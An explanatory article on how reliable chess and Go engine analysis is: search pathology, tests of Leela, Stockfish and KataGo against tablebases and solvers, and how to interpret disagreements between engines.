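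Regan and his colleague Tamal Biswas then looked for the depth at which an engine exposes the mistakes of players at different levels, using about 1.08 million moves from 17,500 games. Stronger players' mistakes took deeper searches to expose on average, though even for the best players the average was barely above depth 10. An engine's mistakes presumably take a deeper search to expose. But the method can't find the deepest mistakes, because it treats the engine's longest search as the truth and counts any mistake that search misses as a correct move.

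### Search pathology

Around 1980, two researchers independently found that minimax can make a decision less reliable as it searches deeper. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Pathology* page credits Don Beal, who built a simple mathematical model of minimax and was surprised to find that the values it carried back were slightly less trustworthy than the evaluations it started from. Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, showed that deeper search makes the decision more and more random on infinitely many game trees. Nau (1983) reported that this happens for a wide class of evaluation functions.

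A small model shows where the extra errors come from. In the model, every position has two legal moves and is either won or lost for the player to move. The values of the two resulting positions are independent. Let k be the share of positions that are lost.

A position is lost only if both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. Each does so with probability 1 − k. For the share of lost positions to stay the same from one level of the tree to the next,

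k = (1 − k)²

which gives k = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.38.

Now suppose the engine searches one ply and applies an imperfect evaluation to the resulting positions. The evaluation rates a lost position as won with probability L and a won position as lost with probability W, and its mistakes are independent.

If the position is lost, both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. The engine will wrongly evaluate the original position as won if it misjudges either of these. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − W)², which is about 2W when W is small.

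Only one move wins in a share 2k(1 − k)/(1 − k) = 2k of won positions, or about 76%. The engine misses the win if it misjudges the position after that move, which happens with probability about L. In the other 24%, both moves win, and the engine misses the win only if it misjudges both resulting positions, which is rare enough to ignore. The new error rate for won positions is therefore about 0.76L.

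Two plies of search multiply an error rate by 2 × 0.76 ≈ 1.53, or an average of √1.53 ≈ 1.24 per ply. If the evaluation is wrong 1% of the time, the exact formulas give the following error rates.

| Plies searched | Lost positions judged won | Won positions judged lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 6 | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 7.2% | 7.7% |

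The choice of move also gets worse. Suppose one of two moves wins and the other loses. The engine picks the wrong one if it misjudges both resulting positions, and it has to guess if it gives both the same verdict. Its error rate is therefore ½(L + W), where L and W are the chances of misjudging a lost and a won position. Searching each resulting position ten plies deep raises the rate from 1% to about 7.4%. *Minimax Pathology and Real Number Minimax Model* (2004) gives the limit as depth increases as 50%, the same as choosing at random.

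Minimax always takes the highest or lowest value, so it doesn't average out the evaluation's mistakes. In a lost position, it selects any mistake that looks like a win.

### Why chess mostly escapes

In the model, a position's value is independent of the values of neighboring positions. This describes chess badly, because a player who is a rook ahead usually has many winning moves, and most positions a few moves later are winning too.

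In the model, errors grow with search depth because 76% of won positions have only one winning move. If that share were s instead, two plies of search would multiply the error rate by about 2s, so errors would shrink with depth if s were below one half. Bratko and Gams, and also Beal, made essentially the same argument, that minimax works in real games because moves from the same position tend to lead to positions of similar value. Nau showed with a simple game that a strong dependence between a position and its descendants removes the pathology.

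Judea Pearl was not convinced that real games have a strong enough dependence. He pointed instead to lines that end early, for example because a blunder allows mate. Evaluations at the ends of these lines are reliable, and a deeper search reaches more of them.

Luštrek, Gams and Bratko changed a different assumption by giving positions real-valued scores instead of labelling them won or lost. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) explains why this is enough to make deeper search more accurate. Each move changes the score by a limited amount, so positions near an undecided one are also close to undecided, while positions much further down the search tree can be clearly won or lost. An evaluation that is off by up to one pawn can easily mistake a position worth +0.3 for a loss, but not one worth +5. A deeper search applies the same evaluation to clearer positions, where it gets the winner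 wrong less often. In their model, this outweighs the growth of errors as scores are passed back up the tree, without requiring early endings or any other special property.

Nau and colleagues brought these explanations together in 2010, as Nguyen and Ramanujan recount. They found that pathology is worst when there are many moves to choose from, neighbouring positions have unrelated values, and the evaluation has only a few possible scores. Chess has many moves, but its neighbouring positions have strongly related values and its evaluation is in hundredths of a pawn. They did not find pathology to be widespread in real games, though it occurred in certain parts of chess and in variants of Kalah, a board game in which players move seeds between pits. A rating averages over whole games, so it can rise with every doubling even if some positions are pathological.

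### Pathology in Monte Carlo tree search

Nguyen and Ramanujan tested whether Monte Carlo tree search, which might avoid this problem because it averages results instead of taking the extreme, does so in artificial games whose difficulty they could control. Every position in these games is a win for one side. If the player to move is winning, at least one move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with a fixed probability, which they call the critical rate. At a rate of 0, no move is a mistake, and at a rate of 1, a winning player always has exactly one winning move.

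Averaging can fail in such a game even if the evaluation is perfect. Suppose White is winning, each position has two moves, and the critical rate is 1. After Black's reply, all the positions that can follow White's winning move are won for White, as are half of those that can follow the losing move. Two plies later the shares are 75% and 62.5%, and after two more they are about 69% and 66%. If the search spreads its visits evenly over the tree, deeper positions make up most of the average, so the averages for the two moves get closer as the search deepens.

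*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* proves that this happens to UCT when the critical rate is 1 and the exploration constant c is large enough. For a search of 10,000 nodes, the proof requires c to be more than 200,000, which no sensible engine would use. But the effect also appeared in the paper's experiments at much lower values. The researchers generated 500 games for each setting and compared how often UCT chose correctly after 10 simulations and after up to 100,000.

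With a critical rate of 1, more search eventually made the choice of move worse at every setting tested. At 0.9, this happened mainly when there were many moves and the search explored widely, and at 0.5 the problem almost disappeared. A similar problem occurred with alpha-beta search, particularly at rates of 0.7 and above.

To see how chess compares, the researchers used Stockfish 13 to measure critical rates in real positions. The rate was above 0.9 in about 40% to 50% of them. The true rate may be much lower, because the researchers ignored draws and counted a move as a mistake whenever it changed the sign of Stockfish's score. A drop from +0.10 to −0.10 therefore counts as throwing away a win, although the position is very probably drawn before and after.

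Leela and KataGo may also be less exposed than UCT, because their policy networks keep them from exploring too evenly. The researchers left real games and alternatives to UCT's selection rule to future work. They advise anyone who uses the method to plot decision quality against the amount of search before relying on it. They could do this for their artificial games because they could get the right move from the program that generated each game. For the chess measurements, they had to use a 20-ply Stockfish search as a stand-in for the truth, which they admit is not ideal.

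## Engines checked against solved endgames and solved games

Tablebases give the true values of chess positions with seven pieces or fewer, so researchers can judge an engine's moves there without relying on a deeper search. They can have the engine choose a move in every position of an endgame, look up the results, and count the errors that change the outcome. They can run similar tests in awari, a board game that computer scientists have solved completely, and in some Go endgames.

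### Building a tablebase

A tablebase program works backwards from checkmate. For an endgame such as king and rook against king, it follows these steps:

1. List every arrangement of the pieces with each side to move, and mark the checkmates as lost for the side to move.
2. Mark as won every position with a move that leads to a lost position.
3. Mark as lost every position that has legal moves, all of which lead to positions won for the opponent.
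4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing new gets a mark. The remaining positions are draws.

The program makes no estimates. It needs the tables for every endgame that a capture or promotion can lead to, so it has to build the tables for smaller endgames first, and for endgames without pawns before those with pawns.

The fifty-move rule lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Some tablebases ignore the rule, so a few of the positions they list as won are draws under tournament rules.

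revoof, in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, credits Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man with the first free set covering all positions of up to seven pieces. There are about 4.2 × 10^14 legal positions with seven pieces and about 3.8 × 10^16 with eight, or roughly 90 times as many.

In February 2026 the free chess website Lichess put part of the eight-piece set online. *Op1* explains that this part covers positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote until something is captured, and any capture leads to a seven-piece position that is already solved. The programmers could therefore skip most of the other eight-piece endgames. Positions with facing pawns make up 1.3% of all eight-piece positions, but about half of those that players reach in games.

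One such position comes from the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov. Analysts took about thirty years to establish that a bishop move into the corner was Black's only way to draw, a result anyone can now look up.

In *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* on the TalkChess forum, De Man, posting as syzygy, described a program that could build the full set of eight-piece endgame tables on fairly ordinary computers. By May 2026 he had finished two of the 2,520 tables. He estimates that the full set will take up 1.5 to 2 petabytes and doesn't expect anyone to complete it before the end of 2030.

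### Why not grade players with an engine?

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, wanted a large collection of human chess moves with a reliable label for each mistake. They decided against grading the moves with an engine, because no clear rule turns a difference in its scores into a mistake. The labels would have mixed the players' errors with the engine's quirks.

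They used six-piece tablebases instead, counted a move as a blunder only if it changed the outcome, and left out positions that were already lost. This gave them 24.6 million decisions from fast online games between amateurs and 880,000 from international tournaments.

Judged by these labels, the difficulty of the position predicted blunders much better than the player's rating or remaining time did. Even simple move counts helped predict blunders. Among positions with the same number of legal moves, players generally blundered more often when more of those moves were blunders. If the labels had come from an engine, these results could partly reflect which positions the engine evaluated poorly.

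### Leela in three- and four-piece endgames

*On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2021) applied the same definition of a mistake to Leela. It tested the engine in nine endgames, three with three pieces and six with four, on every position where the choice of move could change the result. A move that led to a slower win still counted as correct.

The comparison covered two of Leela's networks. The weak one, from early in training, was rated 1717 and the strong one 3062, based on games between Leela's networks. Each network chose moves first by its policy alone and then with Monte Carlo tree search.

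With three pieces, the strong network made five mistakes without search and none with 400 simulations. The table shows its mistakes with four pieces, including those from the larger searches that Haque (2021) reported in a master's thesis with the same title.

| Endgame (each side also has a king) | Positions tested | No search | 400 simulations | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 | 24 | 6 |
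| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 | 18 | 1 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 | 129 | 52 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 | 5 | 4 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 | 73 | 26 |
| Total | 20,633,233 | 47,581 | 714 | 249 | 89 |

Every increase in search reduced the number of mistakes or left it at zero. In some pawn-against-rook positions, the 2021 paper's percentages contradict its own counts and appear to show 400 simulations doing worse than no search.

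A better network also helped more than a longer search. Even with 1,600 simulations, the weak network made 79,991 mistakes in these endgames, while the strong network made 47,581 without any search.

### When two searches disagree

The totals also help an analyst estimate how often a longer search is right when it overrules a shorter one, assuming exactly one of the two has chosen a correct move.

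Increasing the search from 400 to 1,600 simulations reduced the mistakes from 714 to 89. At worst, all 89 were in positions that the shorter search had got right. The longer search would then have corrected all 714 of the shorter search's mistakes, and it would have been right in 89% of the positions where only one of the two searches was right.

| Comparison | Longer search right when only one is right |
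|---|---|
| No search against 1,600 simulations | At least 99.8% |
| 400 against 1,600 simulations | At least 89% |
| 800 against 1,600 simulations | At least 74% |

The true figures are probably higher, since Haque found that the network and the shorter searches had also got wrong most of the positions that a longer search got wrong. But the guarantee weakens as the two searches get closer in length, and a chess analyst who lets an engine run twice as long is comparing two fairly close searches.

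### When more search picks a worse move

Haque lists 19 four-piece positions in which the strong network's first choice was correct but the searches with 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations were all wrong. These positions account for about a fifth of the 89 mistakes that remained at 1,600 simulations.

In one of them, White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. White wins by moving the pawn two squares, while moving the king to b3 only draws. In the winning line both pawns promote, and White then gives three checks with the new queen. The last check, from a1 along the first rank, forces Black's king to step aside, and White captures the queen behind it.

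| Simulations | Leela's choice | Result with perfect play |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pawn move | Win |
| 400, 800 and 1,600 | King move | Draw |
| About 2,700 and above | Pawn move | Win |

The policy network ranked the correct pawn move only slightly above the king move, with priors of 35.6% and 34.8%. The value network scored the king move higher, at 0.146 against 0.105 for the pawn move, on a scale where 0 is a draw and 1 is a win. As visits increased, the prior counted for less and the search followed the value network's scores.

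The check from a1 comes 15 half-moves into the line. The value network scores the position after the check at 0.993, but it scores the early positions in the line as close to a draw. The search began to favour the pawn move at around 1,500 simulations. At 2,200, the move's average value jumped as the search reached the won positions, and from 2,700 the engine played the pawn move.

An analyst who ran searches of 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations would have got the king move all three times, but stopping there would have given a worse result than not searching at all.

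In another position, Black's rook is checking White's king, and White has a pawn one step from promotion. The king can go to d3 or d5, which both win, or to c3, which only draws. The network chose c3, and so did the search with 400 simulations. The value network rated both c3 and d3 as wins, with scores of 0.914 and 0.850. c3 kept the highest average for the first 6,000 simulations, and Leela switched to a winning move only at about 12,000. More search never made this choice worse, but four or even ten times as many simulations as the original 400 would not have corrected it.

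The longest failure occurred in a five-piece endgame, queen and rook against queen. Leela chose a winning move for the first 36 simulations, then chose drawing moves until simulation 80,187, when it settled on a different winning move. Someone who started at 36 simulations and kept doubling would have got a wrong answer after each of the first eleven doublings. Haque identifies this as a local case of search pathology.

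Such failures are rare, but nothing in the search output marks them. Distance to mate isn't a reliable warning either. In queen against rook, the mistakes that remained after 400 simulations were all far from mate, but in two other endgames some remained close to mate. In the longest win of the five-piece endgame, where mate takes 131 half-moves, Leela chose a winning move without search and kept it when searching.

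### Comparing Stockfish with Leela

In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (2023), Sadmine, Husna and Müller tested both engines on 17 endgames with three to five pieces, using a 1% sample of the five-piece positions. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, compared with 1.32% and 1.07% for Leela. Leela did better in most of the four-piece endgames, and Stockfish did better in most of the five-piece ones.

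These figures don't show which engine is better at endgames. The researchers set both engines to an Elo of 2850, which they describe as the highest available for Stockfish. They don't explain how the setting works, but Haque notes that Stockfish at its lower skill levels is designed to pick weaker moves some of the time. If the 2850 setting did the same, it caused some of the mistakes.

Leela also seems to have been well below full strength. In queen-against-queen endgames, it made 21,396 mistakes without search, compared with 3,075 for the strong network that Haque and colleagues used on a similar number of positions.

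A more basic problem with the comparison without search is that Stockfish has no policy network, although the paper refers to the "raw policies" of both engines. Stockfish's network only evaluates positions, as the paper's background section explains. Using it to choose a move means scoring the position after each legal move and picking the best, which is already a search of one half-move. The closest match in Leela would be to choose moves the same way with its value network.

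The researchers then gave both engines 400 nodes in four sets of positions where their results had differed clearly. Both improved greatly, and Leela still made fewer mistakes. But Stockfish searches 400 nodes in well under a thousandth of a second. A test at equal time, with both engines at full strength, would be closer to how analysts use them.

Some of the mistakes would not matter to anyone using a normal search. Without search, Stockfish failed to keep the win 2,388 times with a queen and a rook against a single pawn, a material advantage that is rarely hard to win with. White was attacking the pawn in 87% of these positions.

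### Awari, checkers and Othello

Solving a whole game lets researchers grade complete games between programs. In awari, players move 48 stones around a board and try to capture more than half of them. The Register (2002) reported that John Romein and Henri Bal had computed the best move and result for all 889,063,398,406 positions that can occur. The computation took 51 hours on 72 processors and showed that awari is a draw if both sides play perfectly.

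Romein and Bal then reexamined the games that two of the best programs, Marvin and Softwari, had played against each other at the 2000 Computer Olympiad. The programs had played a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time, according to *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025), although people had assumed that both were almost perfect.

That sounds worse than it was, because Romein and Bal counted a move as wrong if it led to fewer captures than possible, even when it didn't change the winner. Still, the main evidence about these programs before 2002 was their results against people and each other, which didn't show how many captures they were missing.

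Checkers and Othello are less useful for grading moves because their solutions don't include the value of every position that two imperfect programs might reach. Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved in 2007 that checkers is a draw with perfect play, and Hiroki Takizawa announced the same result for Othello in 2023. Both solutions establish the value of the starting position and a way to secure it.

### KataGo against an exact solver

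Go doesn't get simpler as the board fills up, so programmers can't build tablebases for it as they do for chess, but they can solve very small boards. *Revisiting 5x5 through the lens of KataGo*, a personal page, compares the engine with an optimal game on a 5x5 board. KataGo mostly agreed with the optimal moves, but at one point it rated alternatives 1.5 points better than the move in the solution.

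Husna and Müller used full-size boards on which most of the territory is already safe and the rest is split into small regions that don't affect one another. An exact solver works out the possible play in each region separately, then combines the results. It can handle solutions more than 60 moves long.

One study used 22 problems from a book on the mathematics of Go endgames. White wins each by half a point with perfect play, so a one-point mistake loses the game. In versions modified for a solver, KataGo's strong network chose a winning move 62% of the time without search and 77% with 100 visits.

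The researchers then doubled the search ten times, to 102,400 visits. With a weak network, the results on these problems improved steadily, but with the strong one they improved at first and then got worse. As in the chess endgames, a fall in the success rate means that the longer search spoiled more positions than it corrected. The size of the decline is uncertain because KataGo's choices vary between runs and each set has only 22 problems.

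In one problem, KataGo began choosing a winning move after 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one with more visits. In another, it never found the only winning move, even with more than 200,000 visits. It kept switching between three losing moves and estimated White's chance of winning at about 30% to 34%, although White wins with perfect play.

KataGo also played the solver from 120 easier positions that White should win. As White, KataGo won 109 and lost 11 (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*). The solver won all 120 when it played White.

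Problems like these are designed to be hard for an engine. The winning move may be worth only slightly more than the alternatives, and the difference may not appear for dozens of moves. These problems don't measure how often KataGo makes mistakes in ordinary games, but the same kind of choice can decide a close game.

### From five pieces to a full board

To judge how much an analyst can learn from these tests about a middlegame with 25 pieces, the obvious approach is to see how Leela's error rate changes as pieces are added.

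| Simulations | Three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.009% | 0.23% | 1.86% |
| 400 | 0 | 0.0034% | 0.086% |
| 1,600 | 0 | 0.0004% | 0.028% |

With 400 simulations, Leela's mistake rate rises about 25-fold from four pieces to five. If it rose that fast again with each of the next two pieces, Leela would make mistakes in over half of all seven-piece positions, which is hard to believe of such a strong engine. The five-piece figure comes from a single endgame, which Haque chose partly because it contains positions that people find difficult. Three averages over different sets of endgames aren't enough to forecast the rate for 25 pieces.

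The choice of positions also matters. Haque and colleagues counted every possible position equally, while Anderson and colleagues used positions that players had reached. De Man (as syzygy, 2026) points out in *Tablebase suggestion* that in a random position with many pieces, the best move is often just a capture. In real games, the pieces usually defend each other. Tablebases also include positions that cannot arise in legal play. The longest win for White in one of his new eight-piece tables starts with two knights giving check at once, which no legal move can produce.

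Engines may well do better on a full board than these tests suggest. Apart from a few positions, the tests used at most 1,600 simulations, far fewer than Leela uses in competition. Haque found that the network without search made more mistakes in kinds of positions that were rare in the endgame. If that is because fewer of them appeared in its training, it may be more reliable in ordinary middlegames, which appeared far more often.

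However, search has an advantage in small endgames that it loses on a full board. In the position with two pawns, search corrected Leela's mistake because 15 half-moves were enough to win a queen and make the result clear. In a quiet middlegame, even a much longer line may end in a position as unclear as the one it started from. KataGo's failures also show that search can achieve little when the network can't separate winning moves from losing ones.

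Although the error rates therefore can't be applied to the full board, errors can arise in the same way there. Leela uses the same kind of network and search rule with 25 pieces as with four, so a misleading value network can also lead it away from a good move on the full board.

The new eight-piece tables allow a closer test. Researchers could run a short and a long search on positions from real games and count how often the longer search was right when only one was. One available position comes from a 1976 game between Tigran Petrosian and Viktor Korchnoi. The game ended in a draw, although the tables show that White was winning, and Lichess describes the win as tricky to find even with an engine's help.

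## When Stockfish and Leela disagree

No tablebase covers positions with 25 pieces, so an analyst who doubts one engine's move usually checks it with another. Stockfish and Leela often give different scores, and sometimes opposite verdicts. Spectators at the Top Chess Engine Championship can see this during the game, because the broadcast shows both engines' scores. The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler reported on three 100-game finals between the two engines, played in 2020 and early 2021, in *The TCEC18 Computer Chess Superfinal*, *The TCEC19 Computer Chess Superfinal* and *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal*. Some of the disagreements he describes are only differences in the units of their scores, while others decided games.

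### Different scales

In game 24 of season 18, Stockfish scored a position at 6.68 in White's favour and Leela scored it at 0.77. Sadler attributes part of the gap to Leela's tendency to give low scores.

Leela's network predicts a result Q between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win), which the program converts into centipawns. Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, gives an older formula for the conversion, which with rounded constants is

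score = 111.7 × tan(1.562 × Q)

A Q of 0.5, or an expected score of 75%, converts to an evaluation of +1.11. An expected score of 95% converts to about +6.7 and 97.5% to about +12.8, so a small change near the top of the scale nearly doubles the displayed evaluation. Two engines can therefore both evaluate White as winning and still display very different numbers.

The scale doesn't fully explain the disagreement in game 24. If Leela used this formula during the match, its 0.77 meant an expected score of about 69% for White, which left Black real chances in a position that Stockfish went on to win.

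Converting both engines' scores to expected results makes them easier to compare, but not fully comparable. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) converted Stockfish's scores to Leela's scale and found that the two were still not directly comparable. Leela gave the extreme values of −1 and 1 only when it had found a forced mate, while Stockfish gave them whenever a win or loss was likely enough.

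### Different moves, same result

Games 21 and 22 of season 18 started from the same opening. As Black, Stockfish gave up a central pawn on move five to open the position. Leela, playing Black in the return game, retreated a bishop and kept the centre closed. Both games ended in draws.

Two draws don't prove that the moves have the same true value, but they give no reason to call either one a mistake.

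### Missed tactics

Game 49 of season 20 seemed to be heading for a draw until Leela, as Black, moved its king into the corner. Stockfish had predicted a rook move that would have kept Black's position solid. Three moves later Stockfish sacrificed a knight to open the way to Black's king, and it went on to win. Leela's original line defended with a rook, but a quiet queen move breaks that defence.

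Sadler found that Leela chose the king move no matter how deep he let it search. Running Leela for longer would therefore have seemed to support the mistaken move, while checking Stockfish's preferred move would at least have raised a doubt.

In game 9 of season 19, Stockfish miscalculated. Leela sacrificed two pieces as White, and Stockfish's score reached −1.55, a clear advantage for Black, while Leela's was −0.11. According to Sadler, Stockfish had apparently misjudged a knight move at the end of its main line. It changed its plan at move 16, before that line could be played, and its score then moved to roughly level, close to Leela's. The game was a draw.

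A tactical disagreement can depend on a single square. In game 97 of season 20, Stockfish's score was 6.15 and Leela's was 0.88 after White moved its king to a2. Leela had concentrated on moving the king to b2. Moving it to a2 left b2 free for White's queen, which could go there five moves later and tie down Black's rook. Stockfish won the game.

### Fortresses and lasting attacks

A longer search can uncover a tactic by reaching the position where its gain appears. A fortress is harder to detect this way because further moves change little. The defender has less material but has arranged its pieces so that the attacker can't get through. Searching another ten moves still leads to positions where the attacker has more material, and an evaluation that doesn't account for the fortress will still show an advantage for the attacker.

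In game 34 of season 18, Leela gave up its queen and two pawns for three pieces. Stockfish scored the position at 2.41 in its own favour. Twenty moves later, Leela had set up a fortress and Stockfish's score was still climbing, but Leela didn't lose the game.

Slow attacks cause the opposite problem, because an engine's search can count the extra material long before it finds the danger. Leela won game 65 of the same match as White after a queen sacrifice that left Black with a queen and three pawns for two pieces. White planned to drive the king into the corner with a knight check, bring up the other knight and a rook, and give mate on h7. At the sacrifice, Leela's score was +1.46 and Stockfish's was +0.19. One move later, Stockfish's score was +2.41, above Leela's +1.69. A difference between the two engines' scoring scales can't explain that jump.

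Stockfish played that match with its old hand-written evaluation, so these two games are weak evidence of how a current version would judge the same positions. Stockfish had a neural network by season 19, but it still took a long time to detect some attacks.

### The line AlphaZero scored at 77.3%

The organisers of the season 20 final put the most balanced openings first. Games 5 and 6 started from a line in which White has given up a rook and two pawns for a knight and is attacking Black's king. White won both games, with Stockfish playing White in game 5 and Leela in game 6.

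Sadler had studied the line about three years earlier for a book on AlphaZero. When he gave AlphaZero the position after Black's 13th move, it chose to move the queen to h4, with an expected score of 77.3%. If White never lost, that would mean about 55% wins and 45% draws.

Stockfish 9 had rated the same position as perfectly defensible for Black until it searched to a high depth, and Sadler suggests that this was still true when the organisers chose the opening. He assumed Stockfish was slow to find White's main idea, a bishop sacrifice on g6 followed by queen and rook on the h-file and mate on h8. Both engines played AlphaZero's queen move in the final. In the game Stockfish lost, its score was only 0.40 in White's favour after its 25th move, but jumped to 2.13 after White's 28th.

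Here the deeper search later reached the same judgement that AlphaZero had already made. White's two wins against different defenders support that judgement, but they don't prove that the queen move wins by force, because both defenders had many chances to make mistakes afterwards.

### When the reference changes

AlphaZero beat Stockfish 8 in a match, and Klein ran later versions of Stockfish on key positions from game 8, which AlphaZero won, giving each version a few minutes on an ordinary desktop processor. At move 22, Stockfish 8 had moved a rook to a8. The scores below are from the point of view of White, played by AlphaZero.

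| Version | Preferred rook move at move 22 | Score at move 22 | Score of an endgame position from the same game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | a8 | −0.35 | 0.00 |
| Stockfish 11 | a8 | Slightly better for Black | +0.25 |
| Stockfish 12 | a8 | 0.00 | +1.04 |
| Stockfish 14 | d8 | +0.47 | +1.12 |

Stockfish 14 scored the move to a8 at +1.00 and classed it as a blunder. With Stockfish 12 as the reference, the same move has an evaluation loss of zero because it was that version's first choice. Stockfish 12's score did not reflect White's advantage until a move later, when it rose to +0.91.

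The largest change in the endgame score came between versions 11 and 12. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) describes version 12, from September 2020, as the first official release with a neural network and puts its gain over version 11 at roughly 130 Elo. In another position from the game, Klein measured about 4.6 million positions per second for version 12 and 7.5 million for version 11. The score changed even though version 12 searched fewer positions, so the better evaluation probably mattered more than the amount of search.

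The true value of the move to a8 never changed. Version 14's evaluation is better informed than version 8's, but it is still an estimate, and the change from +0.47 to +1.00 may or may not mean that the move turned a draw into a loss. AlphaZero's win doesn't settle the question, because Stockfish 8 could have made the losing mistake in the 46 moves that followed. Later versions could change the evaluation again. *PAWN* (2026) lists Stockfish 18 at 3692 Elo, and version 19 has already replaced it.

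### Settling a dispute

A longer search is the easiest thing to try. It can bring one engine's evaluation into line with the other's, as in the AlphaZero line, or reverse an engine's own earlier evaluation, as in Plaskett's puzzle. It did neither for Leela's king move in game 49.

Stepping through the disputed line often works better. *Leela outplays SF Dev in a position that SF evaluates as draw* (2019), a TalkChess forum thread, discusses an endgame in which White's bishop is shut in behind pawns. In one variation, Leela's line was scored at −1.17, in Black's favour. A user followed it for 15 moves and had Stockfish evaluate the resulting position. Stockfish scored it at 0.00, based on a line in which White captures a pawn. When the user played Leela's king move instead, Stockfish's score fell to −1.10.

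The engines therefore agreed about the position after the king move but disagreed about whether White had to play it, which left the user a much smaller question to check. He thought most disputes between the two engines would be resolved this way if both had enough time, though he offered this only as an impression.

Users can also play the position out. In the same thread, BrainFish, a relative of Stockfish, defended the white side against Leela and lost. Some posters suspected a forced loss too deep for Stockfish to find. The user who had stepped through the line replied that BrainFish might have played badly. Stockfish evaluated the position at 0.00 after move 14 of that game and at −0.56 after White's next move. The same user kept reaching tablebase draws when he left Leela's long line at different points. Each tablebase result is certain for the position at the end of a line, but the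 engines chose the moves leading there, so the draws did not settle the original question.

The result is more informative when each engine plays the position from both sides, as in the championship, where the engines swap colours and repeat each opening. If White wins both games, the position probably favours White, but if the same engine wins both, the difference in skill probably mattered more.

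An engine's skill can also determine whether an advantage shows up at all. Sadler ran many engine games from a position in game 8 of season 18 where White had several pieces under attack, and concluded that White always won as long as Stockfish was playing White. The position may have been objectively won, but his games mainly showed that Stockfish could win it.

Tournament adjudication can settle a disagreement between Stockfish and Leela only in a tablebase position, where the organisers can look up the true value. The other adjudication rules save time, but they apply only once the engines agree. The championship stops a game and awards a win when both engines have reported a decisive score for several moves, and it declares a draw when both scores have stayed near zero for long enough.

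Correspondence players have days to think about each move. Klein notes that they now use engines and that their games are usually of very high quality. They sometimes reject a move that an engine plays at tournament speed. In the first game of season 19, Leela advanced a kingside pawn in a position that correspondence players already knew. They had preferred a small queenside pawn move that Sadler calls mysterious. Its purpose became clearer when Black's knight jumped to a4, a square the pawn would have guarded.

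Their choice may have come from their own judgement or from days of engine analysis. Leela still drew the game, so the result doesn't show that its move was a mistake. A correspondence game is a demanding test of a move because the opponent has an engine and plenty of time, but a single game is limited evidence.

### Equal computing power

A disagreement may just mean that one engine had more time. Giving both the same number of nodes doesn't solve this, because Leela does far more work on each node.

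The consistency-check study matched the engines by playing strength instead. It gave Leela 400 nodes a move and adjusted Stockfish 15.1's node count until the two scored about equally over at least 1,000 games.

| Stockfish's evaluation | Nodes needed to match Leela's 400 | Stockfish nodes per Leela node |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | About 81,000 | About 200 |
| Hand-written | About 4,100,000 | About 10,000 |

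Stockfish would have needed 81,000 nodes to match Leela in ordinary games. Searching that many takes about 16 milliseconds at the 5 million nodes per second that Klein measured for Stockfish 14. The endgame comparison gave each engine 400 nodes, roughly a two-hundredth of that number.

The ratio of 200 to 1 applies only to one version of Stockfish, one Leela network and very short searches, and the engines may gain different amounts from each further doubling. Matching them by time is also difficult because Leela runs on a graphics card and Stockfish on an ordinary processor, so someone has to decide which card is a fair match for which processor. Even engines of equal strength can fail in different positions, which matters more than their average score when checking a particular move.

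### Is agreement independent evidence?

One user in the TalkChess thread ran a second Leela network on the disputed endgame for more than 30 million nodes, and it scored the position at 0.93 in Black's favour. An earlier network had given 0.92 after about 1.4 million nodes. Both networks came from the same project and used the same kind of search, so they could easily share a misjudgement.

Stockfish and Leela aren't fully independent either, since Stockfish's developers trained version 19 on Leela's scores. Klein reported in 2022 that the developers were already using positions from Leela's games, together with its scores. A network trained this way learns to reproduce Leela's scores. Random errors in the scores tend to average out over billions of positions, but if Leela consistently overrates a certain kind of attack, Stockfish's network will probably learn to overrate it too.

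Suppose two engines classify positions as winning for White or not, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of positions and both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They therefore agree in 82% of positions, and their shared classification is wrong in 1/82, or about 1.2%, of those.

Now suppose that half of each engine's errors come from a shared flaw, which makes both wrong in 5% of positions. In the other 95%, each errs independently about 5.3% of the time, which keeps its total error rate at 10%. Both engines are then wrong in about 5.3% of all positions and both right in about 85.3%.

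| Positions misjudged through a shared flaw | How often the engines disagree | How often they are wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 0% | 10% |

Each engine's accuracy is the same in every row, but as the shared errors increase, the engines disagree less often and their agreement becomes less reliable. An analyst could therefore mistake a drop in disagreements for greater accuracy. Adding a third engine with the same flaw wouldn't help. In the middle row, unanimous answers from three engines would still be wrong about 5.8% of the time.

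The percentages are invented, but researchers could measure the real overlap in solved endgames by counting the positions that both engines get wrong. If the engines' errors were independent, they would both get the same winning position wrong only about 0.02% of the time, given the error rates from the earlier endgame tests without search. A much higher figure would show that their errors overlap, but not that the shared training data caused the overlap. Some positions are hard for any engine, and even Go engines from separate projects have shared blind spots.

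## Errors found without a stronger engine

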